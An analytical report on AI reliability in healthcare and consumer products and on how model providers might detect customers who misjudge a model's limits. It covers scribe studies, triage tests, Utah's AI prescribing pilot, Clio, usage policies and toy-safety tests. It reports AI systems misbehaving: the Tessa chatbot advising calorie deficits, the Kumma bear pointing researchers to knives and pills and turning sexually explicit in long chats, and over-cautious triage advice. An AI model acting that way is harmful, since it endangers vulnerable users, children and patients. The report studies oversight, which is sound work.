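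RT Magazine's *AI Scribe Tools Inferior to Human Clinician Notes* describes a 2026 study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the same recordings of five visits. Thirty raters, who didn't know which notes came from AI, scored the human notes higher for every visit. According to TechTarget, the scribes were less consistent than the clinicians when a recording had background noise, speakers in face masks or non-native English speakers.

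Clinicians' review is the main safeguard in all these products, and it handles omissions worst. The Hospitalist quotes the researcher Topaz, who explains that an omission is harder to spot than an invention because the rest of the note still reads coherently. A hospital therefore needs to know how many errors get past the clinician who signs the note. Neither Taylor and colleagues nor Fox and colleagues measured that number.

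The best trial of deployed scribes doesn't provide a rate of clinically significant inaccuracies either. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians to Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or usual practice for two months. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports modest improvements in burnout with both products, one mild patient safety event, and clinically significant inaccuracies that appeared "occasionally" in the AI-generated notes. "Occasionally" could mean one note in ten or one in a thousand, which doesn't help a hospital decide how carefully its doctors must read the notes.

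### Tessa

In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, was about to close its helpline. It also offered Tessa, a chatbot that taught a short programme on body image. Researchers had written Tessa's replies in advance. Such a chatbot may misunderstand a message, but it can send only those replies. In a trial with 700 women at risk of eating disorders, the programme had modestly reduced their worries about weight and shape.

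That month an activist, Sharon Maxwell, tried Tessa, and the bot recommended that she count calories, weigh herself every week and eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Such advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The charity took Tessa offline within days.

Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, told NPR that it had added generative AI in a system upgrade and that its contract with the charity allowed this. The charity replied that nobody had told it about the change and that it would not have approved it. If so, the charity thought it was offering a fixed script while its users were talking to a language model. Its belief about the error rate was sensible for the old product and supported by the trial, but Cass had since replaced that product. On Cass's account the charity could have known about the change, though a contract clause is a poor way to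 tell a customer about it.

Either Cass, the application developer, or the charity, which deployed Tessa, could have found the problem by asking the chatbot how to lose weight. A model provider that could read the conversations might have found it too, since a chatbot for people with eating disorders clearly shouldn't recommend a calorie deficit. The provider would only have needed to know who the chatbot was for, which a system prompt often reveals.

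### Good models, poor results

Tessa gave bad advice, but users can also do badly with a model that can give the right answer. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain doctor-written descriptions of medical situations. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home.

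When given the same descriptions directly, the models on average named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 percent. Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group chose the right level of care just as often and named relevant conditions more often.

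The models' knowledge failed to reach participants for several reasons. Many participants left out symptoms because they didn't know which ones mattered, and the models answered without them. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people described the symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in similar terms, and a model told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In other conversations, the model mentioned the right condition among several, but the participant picked a different one.

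A developer who had tested these models on the written cases would have expected about 95 percent accuracy but delivered about a third. Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patient, a cheap test that many developers use, and these simulated patients did better than the real participants. However, the participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or less clearly. Newer models may also ask better questions.

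Evidence on newer models comes mostly from tests without patients. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or whether a relative played down the symptoms. For four emergency cases, which covered only asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes, it recommended care within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department in 33 of 64 answers (51.6 percent). The asthma cases accounted for 28 of these 33 errors. It made no such errors in 128 answers about four classic emergencies, including stroke and meningitis.

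*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the measured failure came from the test. Ramaswamy and colleagues had required a single letter from A to D and forbidden follow-up questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the basic version of the same 60 cases through six other models, which chose an acceptable level of care 81.8 percent of the time. On the four emergencies, the models underestimated the urgency in 17 percent of answers in the original format and 50 percent of answers in ordinary prose. All the prose answers counted as errors advised same-day care, which the graders had to record as 24 to 48 hours because the scale had no level between that and emergency care.

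This weakens the figure of 51.6 percent, but it does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test it in Australia. If the format of the answer can triple the measured error rate, a developer has to test in the format its users will see and decide in advance what counts as a wrong answer.

People often use AI for medical advice, but this use is poorly measured. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32 percent of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Among people who look up health information with AI, 41 percent gave deciding whether to see a provider as a major reason. But a systematic review, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found only four qualifying studies, all of older tools that follow fixed rules. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and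 Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 real sessions with Symptomate, a public symptom checker that offers a version with a language model. The data include who used the tool, what it recommended and what people planned to do next, but they can't show how often the recommendation was right because the developer doesn't learn what was wrong with the patient.

### Too much caution

A developer can also underrate a model, so that pL < C < qL, and add a safeguard it doesn't need. In medicine, C can include the treatment a patient misses when the product sends them to a doctor they can't afford or can't get an appointment with. ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor in 64.8 percent of its answers to cases that needed only monitoring at home.

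Models now do well enough on some medical tasks that underestimating them is a real risk. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students in which those with a language model made the correct diagnosis in 77.5 percent of cases, compared with 32.4 percent for those without one. A model also raised physicians' accuracy in the experiment on false reliance described earlier. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which an AI checker with access to patients' records agreed with clinicians on 93.2 percent of the statements in hospital summaries. A developer that rules out such a checker because of how Whisper performed in 2023 may leave more errors in its notes.

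In each of these successes, the model received a complete written case or record, and the people who used its answer had at least some medical training. Neither was true for the participants in Bean and colleagues' study. So the same model could deserve trust as a second reader for a physician but very little as an adviser to the public, and a developer could be too cautious about the first product and too confident about the second.

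### Utah's prescription pilot

One way to find the right level of caution is to start with every safeguard and remove them as results come in. Utah has let Nolla Health take this approach since October 2026. Its app prescribes acne treatment without a doctor's visit, from $4.99 a month (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). Adults fill out a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles, and the software then selects a treatment. It can choose only from preapproved skin treatments and can't prescribe pills (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). Patients with severe or complex acne go to a human doctor (Sunil, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, 2026).

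*Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (Leib, 2026) describes Nolla's plan for physicians to review the app's prescriptions in three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out. For up to 500 more patients, the app prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the last stage, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the app passes to a person. Reports differ on whether the later reviews happen daily, weekly or monthly. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

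The short list limits the harm an error can do, L, and the reviews let the company estimate the error rate, p, before it removes the safeguard. Neither step requires trusting the model in advance. With Tessa, by contrast, a supplier replaced pre-written replies with generated ones and the charity kept its old estimate of the risk.

The reviews are still small. At 95 percent confidence, 100 patients without a serious event only rule out serious event rates above about 3 percent, and 500 rule out rates above 0.6 percent. An app can also easily meet the agreement target by luck. One with a true physician agreement rate of 93 percent would still score at least 95 out of 100 about 29 percent of the time. The Utah Department of Commerce set a higher target for Legion Health, which renews prescriptions. It requires more than 98 percent agreement on Legion's first 250 requests and more than 99 percent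 on the next 1,000.

Physicians can also agree with a recommendation that is wrong, especially if they see the app's choice before making their own. The agreement figures published so far come from the companies. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its recommendations in real cases. Doctronic, which began renewing prescriptions in Utah in January 2026, claims a 99 percent match with physicians' treatment plans, according to Deseret News (2026).

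The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to exclude or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from its software's outputs. The furniture shop, by contrast, could partly shift the cost of its errors to customers through its terms. The agreement relaxes only state rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the app is a medical device that needs federal approval, and whether federal law lets software prescribe at all.

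The short list prevents a dangerous prescription, but it can't prevent the app from treating another condition as acne. If that happened once in 200 prescriptions, a 10 percent sample would include one such case in every 2,000 prescriptions on average, and by then ten patients would have had the wrong treatment. The extra reviews for side effects might not find them sooner, because a cream that does nothing for the real condition may cause no side effects.

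## Reviewing how customers use the model

A model provider that can read its customers' requests can look for problems in their products after launch. OpenAI and Anthropic already do this to enforce their rules. In 2025, when the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, asked OpenAI about toys that other companies build on its models, OpenAI replied that it gives companies some tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for policy violations (Murray, Cross and colleagues, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, 2025).

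Anthropic describes its monitoring in similar terms on its Transparency Hub, last updated in July 2026. It adjusts its usage policy and its classifiers (software that sorts text into categories, such as possible fraud) according to how people use its models. It also takes reports from outsiders about security flaws, safety problems and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. In these descriptions, neither company mentions customers who follow the rules but misjudge how reliable the model is.

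A search for violations will usually miss customers who misjudge the model's limitations. If a furniture shop publishes a returns policy that the model invented, the policy contains no forbidden words and the shop hasn't deliberately broken the provider's rules. Companies' published safety frameworks are narrower still, covering catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria, many taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already identified. This isn't surprising, since the frameworks weren't written with support bots in mind. A provider's sales engineers may still correct a large customer's mistakes in private.

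Anthropic's study of AI agents is the closest thing to a search for customers who misjudge a model's limitations. It estimated how risky customers' uses were and how often a person was involved. Its purpose was to learn how people use agents, but a provider could use the same methods to find and correct particular companies' mistakes.

### Signals that a developer is mistaken

Errors alone don't show that a developer has misjudged a model, so a provider needs evidence of what the developer believes and which safeguards the product lacks. The failures of legal tools, support bots and medical products suggest six signs of misjudgment, though each can also have a harmless explanation.

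| Signal | Mistaken belief it suggests | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The system prompt asks for exact citations, but the request contains no documents or search tool | The model knows its sources | The developer's software checks each citation after the answer arrives |
| The system prompt contains a line such as "never make mistakes" | An instruction is a guarantee | Somebody copied the line from a template, and the product has real checks as well |
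| Medical or legal answers go straight to the public | Errors are too rare to need human review, or a disclaimer is enough | The developer has measured the error rate, or staff review the answers elsewhere |
| End users keep correcting the product | Errors are rare | Users are disputing true answers that they dislike |
| The product runs on an outdated model | A test from two years ago still settles the matter | The developer knows the old model's faults and prefers them to unknown ones |
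| People complain to the provider, or the developer's own support tickets show confusion | Depends on the complaint | The person complaining is wrong or exaggerating |

A prompt that demands citations without supplying sources is probably the most specific signal that a developer has misjudged the model's limitations. Software can detect it without judging whether any answer is true, by checking whether the prompt demands case names or page numbers and the request contains nothing they could come from.

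Writing "Never make mistakes" in a prompt is a much weaker sign that a developer misjudges the model than asking for citations without supplying documents, because careful developers write such lines too. Suppose that 2 percent of developers are mistaken about the model, and that 60 percent of those write the line, compared with 30 percent of everyone else. Among 10,000 developers, 120 mistaken ones and 2,940 others would write it, so a developer who did would have only about a 4 percent chance of being mistaken. Now suppose that 20 percent of mistaken developers ask for citations without supplying documents, and only 0.5 percent of the others do. Checking for this would find 40 mistaken developers and 49 others, so each developer found would have about a 45 percent chance of being mistaken, but the check would miss the other 160 mistaken developers. These percentages are invented, and a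 provider would have to measure the real ones on products it had already investigated.

Corrections by end users are easy to find because a request to the model normally includes the conversation so far. Software could flag messages such as "no, your website says thirty days". But users correct only the errors they notice. A patient who asks a clinic's bot whether a surgeon is a specialist rarely knows enough to object to a false yes, so few corrections may mean that a product is accurate or that its users can't recognize its errors. Comparing similar products would help, since a provider has a reason to look at one shop's returns assistant if users correct it five times as often as another shop's.

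Providers know which model each request uses because they charge for it, so the use of an outdated model is the easiest signal to collect. By itself it is weak evidence of a misjudgment, because some teams keep an older model on purpose.

Support tickets can directly reveal developers' misconceptions about a model. For example, a developer who asks which setting stops the model from inventing sources mistakenly believes that such a setting exists. The provider can find this misconception without monitoring traffic, but someone has to recognise that the question shows a misunderstanding of the model.

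### Grouping uses without reading the chats

Providers can't read millions of conversations, and their customers wouldn't want them to. A practical search therefore starts by finding out what kinds of product customers have built. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic's existing software does this.

For each conversation, Clio has a model write short answers to set questions, such as what task the user wants done, and uses ordinary software to record simpler facts, such as the number of messages. It then turns each task description into a list of numbers and groups descriptions whose lists are close together. The grouping method, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each description to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. A model reads samples from each group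 and writes a title and a summary. Clio then arranges the groups under broader headings, so an analyst can start at "writing assistance" and work down to help with writing a dark comedy.

Clio has four privacy steps:

- The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out private information.
- Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
- The model that writes the group summaries has the same instructions about private information.
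- Another model reads the finished summaries and removes every group that still contains any.

Tamkin and colleagues treat information as private if it could identify a person or a small organisation, such as a business with 15 employees. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no private information remained in the finished groups. Two of the four steps are instructions to a model, which can fail, so the size limit and the final check are very important. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that formal privacy guarantees are hard to apply to free text, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from such summaries.

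Clio groups conversations accurately and cheaply. In a test on 19,476 invented chats with known topics, it recovered the right categories 94 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

The published Clio results cover individual Claude.ai users and exclude all of Anthropic's business and API customers. But in its later study of agents, Anthropic grouped actions that customers' software had requested through the API, so the method also works on traffic from developers' applications.

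However, the privacy steps hide the individual customer. A group of returns assistants would appear in the results only if enough shops had one. A provider can therefore use the groups only to decide where to look, and somebody then has to trace a group back to the accounts in it. Anthropic has done this for abuse, when Clio helped it find and ban a network of automated accounts that were using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. Doing the same for well-meaning customers is only a proposal.

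### Scoring the risk

Once a provider knows the groups, it can rank them by the harm an error could do. In the agent study, Claude scored the risk of each action from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (substantial harm). It also scored autonomy, which is low when the agent follows explicit human instructions and high when it works independently. Anthropic then averaged the scores within each group.

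| Group of actions | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Responding to fire emergencies and giving fire safety information | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

80 percent of the actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 0.8 percent appeared irreversible.

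In terms of the earlier inequality, the risk score is a rough guide to L, the loss from an error, and the apparent safeguards suggest whether the developer is incurring C. Neither indicates the true error rate p or the developer's estimate of it, q. Medical records score as risky whether the developer is careful or naive. An average score of 3.6 for fire safety could also combine a quiz for trainees with a live emergency service. Anthropic's privacy rules prevent it from checking the scores by reading the underlying requests. Risk scoring exists as research, and it can identify which products deserve a closer look, but not which of their developers are mistaken.

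### Testing the customer's own configuration

A proposed next step is for the provider to copy a flagged product's system prompt and settings and ask the copy made-up questions. Anthropic hires outside experts to test its models on topics in its usage policy, but those tests don't cover what a particular customer has built with the models.

Unlike real conversations, made-up questions contain nobody's personal data and can reveal failures that no user has run into yet. They also let a provider test an assistant without knowing the customer's rules, because it can choose questions to which it knows the right answer. If the provider asks the furniture shop's assistant about the terms of a "Lindqvist lifetime exchange scheme" that it has just invented, the only acceptable reply is that the assistant knows of no such scheme. For a legal assistant, the provider could use false premises, as Magesh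 and colleagues did with the theft of sunlight.

The test can be smaller than one that measures the overall error rate. If a product gives a false answer to one in ten questions about things its documents don't cover, 20 such questions will produce at least one false answer 88 percent of the time. But one false answer doesn't prove that the developer misjudged the model, so the provider needs a pass mark that depends on the risk. Two false answers in 20 may be tolerable for a film recommender but far too many for a pharmacy.

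A copied configuration is also incomplete. The provider has only the passages that retrieval put into past requests, not the whole database, and it must not let a test call the customer's real tools and pay out a refund. A product that filters the model's answers before showing them to users, as Aesthetify's now does, would fail the provider's test but behave well for users. A provider could avoid most of these problems by asking the customer to run the test questions.

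### Warning the customer

If a product fails, the provider would tell its developer. Anthropic plans to send misuse flags directly to business customers, and the same system could also report well-meaning mistakes, though this too is a proposal.

Developers already know that AI can make mistakes, so a useful warning would contain evidence, such as "your assistant invented a rule in its answers to 6 of the 20 test questions, and your system prompt doesn't tell it what to do when the documents have no answer." This gives developers an error rate to compare with what they believed and a gap in the prompt to fix. The provider could also ask whether a person checks the answers, since it usually can't see that.

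How a developer responds to a warning can also show whether they misjudged the model. One who adds a check probably did. One who changes nothing may have a safeguard that the provider can't see, or may have decided that the errors are worth the savings. In either case, another warning won't help.

### How many of the alarms would be false

Because most customers presumably aren't mistaken about the model's limitations, even a good detector would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers, of whom 2,000 are mistaken, and a detector that combines several signals. The detector catches 80 percent of the mistaken customers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It therefore flags 1,600 mistaken customers and 4,900 others, so only about 25 percent of the flagged customers are mistaken. If the provider wrote to everyone flagged, the companies that had made no mistake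 would learn to ignore its letters.

The provider then tests the 6,500 customers' configurations with made-up questions. The test flags 90 percent of the mistaken customers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. That leaves 1,440 mistaken customers and 245 others, so 85 percent of the 1,685 flagged customers are mistaken.

The same result follows from the odds. Before any checks, the odds that a customer is mistaken are 2 to 98. The detector flags mistaken customers 16 times as often as others (80 percent against 5), and the test passes them on 18 times as often (90 percent against 5). Multiplying the initial odds by 16 and 18 gives 576 to 98, which is again a probability of 85 percent.

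The result depends on how common mistaken customers are, which is unknown.

| Share of customers who are mistaken | Flagged by the detector | Of these, mistaken | Left after the test | Of these, mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,375 | 7% | 609 | 59% |
| 2% | 6,500 | 25% | 1,685 | 85% |
| 10% | 12,500 | 64% | 7,425 | 97% |

The calculation also assumes that the two tests err independently, and they probably wouldn't. Suppose that 40 percent of the 4,900 falsely flagged customers, or 1,960, have staff who check every answer. The detector flags them because the provider can't see those checks. The test with made-up questions also flags 90 percent of them, or 1,764, because their model invents things as often as any other customer's. It flags 5 percent of the remaining 2,940, or 147. The final list then has 1,440 mistaken customers and 1,911 others, and the share of mistaken customers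 drops from 85 to 43 percent. The provider could reduce these errors by asking customers whether their staff check the answers, but not by putting more questions to the model.

Even with independent errors, the process misses 560 of the 2,000 mistaken customers, 400 at the detector and 160 at the test. A provider could lower its thresholds to catch more of them, but this would also produce more false alarms. That would be reasonable if flagged customers receive a polite email, but much less so if they lose access. Suspending all 1,685 customers on the list would cut off 245 companies that had done nothing wrong.

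### The Kumma teddy bear

Most of this process is hypothetical, but one case shows how a provider reacted when outsiders did the testing. In November 2025, PIRG published its tests of AI toys, including Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. The testers were adult researchers, so the case doesn't show that any child heard the same responses.

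The bear told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags in a house. When they raised sexual topics early in a conversation, it tended to offer a little information and then change the subject, but in conversations that lasted from ten minutes to an hour, it became explicit. After a researcher mentioned "kink", the bear listed several varieties, asked which would be the most fun to explore, and then introduced further sexual ideas of its own. News stories often also mention its instructions for lighting a match, but those came from a model by the French company Mistral, which the researchers had selected in FoloToy's web interface.

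It isn't known what FoloToy believed. A short test would have revealed the responses about knives, so the company may not have tested much. Its website, unlike those of some competitors, made no claims about robust safeguards. The sexual conversations could reflect a mistaken belief that a model behaves the same in a long conversation as in a short one. Three months earlier, OpenAI had publicly written that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. Curio's toy rocket, which also seems to use OpenAI's technology, kept to much firmer limits, even in long conversations. The difference probably came from what the two toymakers had added to the model.

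Kumma should have been easier for OpenAI to find than most products whose developers misjudged the model, because it also broke OpenAI's rules. Those rules forbid exposing minors to sexual content, and OpenAI confirmed to PIRG that it doesn't permit anyone under 13 to use its models. But a filter that judged the bear's answers one at a time could easily have let them through, since an adult might ask where people keep knives or what "kink" means. The answers are alarming only alongside a system prompt for a cuddly toy, so the software has to check both the prompt and the answers. OpenAI may not have known that FoloToy made toys. When PIRG later tested providers' sign-up processes, OpenAI asked no substantive questions about the planned product, according to Futurism's *Model Behavior*.

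Reviewing real conversations also can't reveal a fault before a user runs into it. If no child had yet talked to the bear about sex for half an hour, OpenAI had no such conversation to find, and only made-up questions could have exposed the fault in advance. R.J. Cross, who oversaw PIRG's tests, blamed the toymakers, saying in Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from ai toy companies* that more diligent companies could have "easily spotted" many of the problems.

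OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days of the report for violating its policies, as OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reported. FoloToy stopped selling its toys, spent a week on what it called a rigorous safety review and resumed sales the same month.

By then, GPT-5.1 was one of the models customers could choose for the bear on FoloToy's website, as Landymore reported in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*. Neither company answered when Landymore asked whether OpenAI had formally restored access. *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, an AFP story published by eNCA, instead reported that the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, according to FoloToy's site. Both reports may be right, since the toy could use one model by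 default and offer others as options.

That menu also limits what a suspension can achieve, because a toymaker that loses one provider can switch the same bear to another provider's model within days without adding the missing safeguards. If FoloToy had received a warning with the test conversations attached, it would at least still have had them when it moved to its next supplier.

Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the Kumma bear did better in PIRG's next round of tests, a year later, cutting off inappropriate conversations even when they were long. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from a newer model and how much from FoloToy's filters. Two of the seven toys tested, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, still failed. Both gave sexually explicit answers, and their filters became less reliable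 as conversations went on. The bunny had also failed in 2025, and its maker had then promised a rigorous review.

Publicity about one AI toy's weak safeguards did not fix the same fault in others. Campaigners counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site in November 2026. A provider that grouped uses by purpose could respond to finding one children's toy with weak safeguards by looking for all the others on its models at once and sending each maker the same long test conversation.

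### What providers cannot see

The provider would first have to know that the toys ran on its models. Futurism's *Toys With Emotions* reports that Alilo claims its bunny, intended for children aged three and up, runs on a small version of an OpenAI model. When a journalist asked in December 2025, OpenAI was still investigating Alilo and whether it was sending any traffic to OpenAI's API, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. A provider's customer list contains whoever pays for access, which may not be the company that sells the product. Alilo could have been using a contractor's account or a cloud company, or its description of the toy could have been wrong.

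Zero data retention rules out most of the process, because the provider has no stored conversations to group and no system prompt to copy. Software could still look for signals while a request runs. OpenAI designed alerts for such customers that contain none of their text, and it could add an alert for requests that ask for citations but include no documents. The customer would then have to run the made-up questions itself. It might well agree, because it would learn its own error rate without showing anyone its data.

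When a cloud company resells a model, the cloud company would have to do the reviewing, and it may not have the text either. For example, Amazon's abuse classifiers wouldn't flag an invented returns policy, so Amazon would have nothing to review for most OpenAI models on Bedrock. A model provider that found a common mistake among its direct customers could ask cloud companies to pass on a general warning, but it couldn't say which of their customers needed it.

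Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that once people have downloaded a model's weights, the provider can neither monitor how they use it nor make them install a correction, whereas a company that hosts its own model can fix it for everyone at once. Application developers who train a downloaded model further on their own data can also weaken its safeguards unintentionally, even if the data are harmless. They could therefore rely on the provider's published safety tests when those tests no longer describe the model in their product. Tse and colleagues add that even providers who host their models have a limited view of what customers build with them.

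Some products divide the work between several models, as Nabla's scribe does. A provider whose model only checked the draft notes would have no sign that another company's speech model had invented a sentence in the transcript.

When human review happens outside a provider's view, the provider can raise false alarms, like the 1,764 in the example above, or be too easily reassured. A system prompt may state that a doctor reads every answer, and a model that scores the product will probably accept this, as Claude did when it wrongly concluded that people were in the loop. The provider can't tell whether the doctor has thirty seconds or ten minutes for each answer, or whether the practice dropped the review last month to save money.

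Complaints and outside tests are the only signals that don't depend on how the developer gets the model. PIRG didn't need OpenAI's records to find out what Kumma would say, because it could buy the bear and talk to it for an hour. Model providers could in the same way test any finished product that they can buy.

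## Documentation, warnings and usage rules

A model provider can't review products whose text it never receives, but it can write documents that all its customers can read. Some, such as model cards, system cards and developer guides, describe the model's limits. In others, the provider warns against certain uses but leaves the decision to the developer. Usage rules are binding, because customers accept them with the contract and can lose access if they break them.

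Researchers at Google proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document stating what a model is for and how well it performs under different conditions. The system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic now publish with new models are much longer and cover safety tests in detail, such as whether the model can tell when it is being evaluated. A developer who wants to know how often the model invents a returns policy will probably find little in them. Warnings are easy to ignore, and medical companies ignored them when they built on Whisper. Usage rules go further than warnings, and Anthropic's are the most detailed.

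### Anthropic's rule for high-risk uses

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November 2026. It covers everyone who sends input to Claude, including customers of cloud companies and the end users of other firms' products. It therefore applies to companies whose prompts Anthropic never sees.

The policy sets two requirements for what it calls a high-risk AI recommendation. First, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" it before anyone uses it to carry out a decision or passes it on as advice to an individual who might rely on it. The reviewer must have enough training or experience to judge the output, any licence the law requires for the work, and the authority to change the recommendation. They remain responsible for its accuracy. Second, the company must clearly tell the person who receives the advice, or whom the decision concerns, that it used AI, though it doesn't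 have to name Claude.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists eleven high-risk areas. Three cover advice to an individual in law, medicine or finance, such as interpreting someone's symptoms or preparing their tax return. The other eight mostly concern decisions about people: credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and professional credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status or disputes. Employment includes setting a worker's shifts, and education includes grading an exam that determines graduation, unless the exam is multiple choice.

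Several related uses are exempt. A product can explain what a law says or how a treatment works, as long as it doesn't apply the information to the user's circumstances. It can give general education on sleep or nutrition and help someone understand a diagnosis that a qualified person has already given them. Internal drafts and research are also exempt if they aren't the final recommendation, as are uses where the model applies a fixed rule and makes no judgment about the individual.

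Anthropic also waives human review for four kinds of decision that go entirely in the person's favour: paying an insurance claim, approving care that a clinician has ordered, granting access to a health service, and granting a public benefit. Partial approvals don't qualify. The exemption makes sense because an insurer whose software wrongly pays a claim bears the loss itself and can decide whether a check is worthwhile, whereas a wrongly refused claim harms the patient. This reasoning is weaker for public benefits, because an agency that pays somebody by mistake may later demand the money back.

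If equipment could injure someone, the policy requires that a qualified person be able to watch it and stop it at any time. The equipment or a separate controller must also enforce limits on things like speed, force or dose, whatever the model outputs. Stating those limits in the system prompt would not be enough. The policy has no similar requirement for a support bot that can pay refunds.

### What the rule would have caught

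The rule's main strength is that it doesn't depend on the developer's estimate of the error rate. A developer who wrongly believes errors are too rare to check for must still arrange a review. But this helps only in the listed areas. The table applies the current policy to products and cases from the earlier sections, as if each had used Claude.

| Product or case | What the policy would require |
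|---|---|
| Symptom chatbot for the public, as in Bean and colleagues' study | A clinician's review before any answer that interprets the user's symptoms |
| Nolla's acne app after the first 100 patients | A clinician's approval before each prescription, which Utah's pilot no longer requires at that stage |
| The brief in *Mata v. Avianca* | A real check by the lawyer, who is the qualified person |
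| New York City's business chatbot | Review if it advises a particular employer on what it may do; none if it only explains the law |
| Tessa | Review if its advice counts as treatment; none if it counts as wellness content. Either way, the policy bans facilitating eating disorders |
| Cursor's support bot | No review, but a notice that the customer is dealing with AI |
| Aesthetify's chatbot | The same |

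The usage rules would not have required a reviewer at either of the companies whose bots invented facts about the business. They would not have required one at the furniture shop either, although checking the assistant's answers would save the shop money at an error rate of 3 percent. The notice would at least have told Cursor's customers that "Sam" was a bot.

The rule is arguably too strict for Nolla, because it requires the same review of a prescription no matter how low the measured error rate is. The policy also doesn't specify how many errors a meaningful review should catch, so a developer can follow the rule and still overestimate its reviewer, who may miss errors as the lawyer in *Farris* did.

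### How the rule changed

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) required a qualified professional to review high-risk advice or decisions that reached the public or concerned an individual. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) clarified that the high-risk requirements applied only to consumer-facing model output, not to dealings between businesses.

Suppose a software firm sells employers a tool that ranks job applicants. Only the employers see the ranking, so in 2025 the firm could have argued that it had no duty to arrange a review. The current policy applies to anyone who uses Claude for a high-risk recommendation, and it lists ranking candidates as an example.

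The disclosure duty is also wider. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, quotes the earlier wording, which required disclosure if a company presented the model's output directly to individuals. A company must now also tell the subject of a decision that AI was involved, so a rejected applicant should find out.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. That may accurately describe how the company enforced them. But a developer who had read the 2025 announcement could reasonably have concluded that the ranking tool was exempt, so developers can misjudge a provider's rules as well as its model.

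The new policy is looser in some respects. Rijo (2026) compares the two versions in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* and notes that the high-risk list no longer includes automatically published media content. A website could therefore publish articles by Claude without an editor and still comply with the high-risk rule. Rijo also notes that Anthropic can now act when it suspects a violation, whereas before it had to learn of one, and that it can now respond with warnings.

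### OpenAI's and Google's rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit customers from building or offering tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". They also prohibit automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. These areas largely match Anthropic's but also include critical infrastructure and the safety components of products.

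The first ban used to apply less clearly to developers. The October 2025 version prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional, which some lawyers mistook for a ban on ChatGPT giving legal advice. The new wording addresses whoever builds the tool. It leaves open what counts as appropriate involvement, so a developer could argue that having a lawyer approve the system prompt is enough.

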